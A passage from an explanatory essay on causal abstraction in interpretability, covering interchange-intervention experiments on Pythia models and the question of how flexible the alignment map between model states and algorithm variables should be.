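
- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

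Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory because of how the output step works, but seems to hold in practice.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that don't solve the task. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses that order to choose one. With a flexible φ, the swaps succeeded every time in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. With linear maps, the swaps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

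Restricting the search to linear maps may miss information that the model stores in another form, but allowing every map makes a successful search uninformative. This problem resembles the earlier dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Intervening on the model doesn't settle that dispute, because the researcher still has to choose how flexible the map may be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar problem in the philosophy of mind. If any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost anything can count as running almost any program. The paper gives an example in which even a small change of description alters the apparent algorithm. The task is to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same result. One system calculates both comparisons and then checks whether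 they match. Another calculates only the first comparison, d₁, and the final answer, d₂. With +1 for true and −1 for false, the product d₁d₂ is the result of the second comparison. Describing the second system by d₁ and d₁d₂ loses no information, but makes the system appear to calculate both comparisons.

A linear map can't perform this multiplication, so requiring linearity would rule out the redescription. Each layer begins with weighted sums, which is the reason for trying linear probes first and also a reason to favour linear maps. This suggests that linear encoding is convenient for a network, but it doesn't prove that networks store everything this way. Sutter and colleagues accept a linear restriction where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise see no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model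 itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

Testing on new material offers some protection. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps no longer worked well. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. For grammatical number, a researcher could learn the subspace from regular nouns such as *prints* and use it to swap *child* and *children*, with verbs that were not in the training sentences. If the verb still changed and the topic did not, the subspace would be unlikely to depend on the final *-s* or on a list of memorised words.
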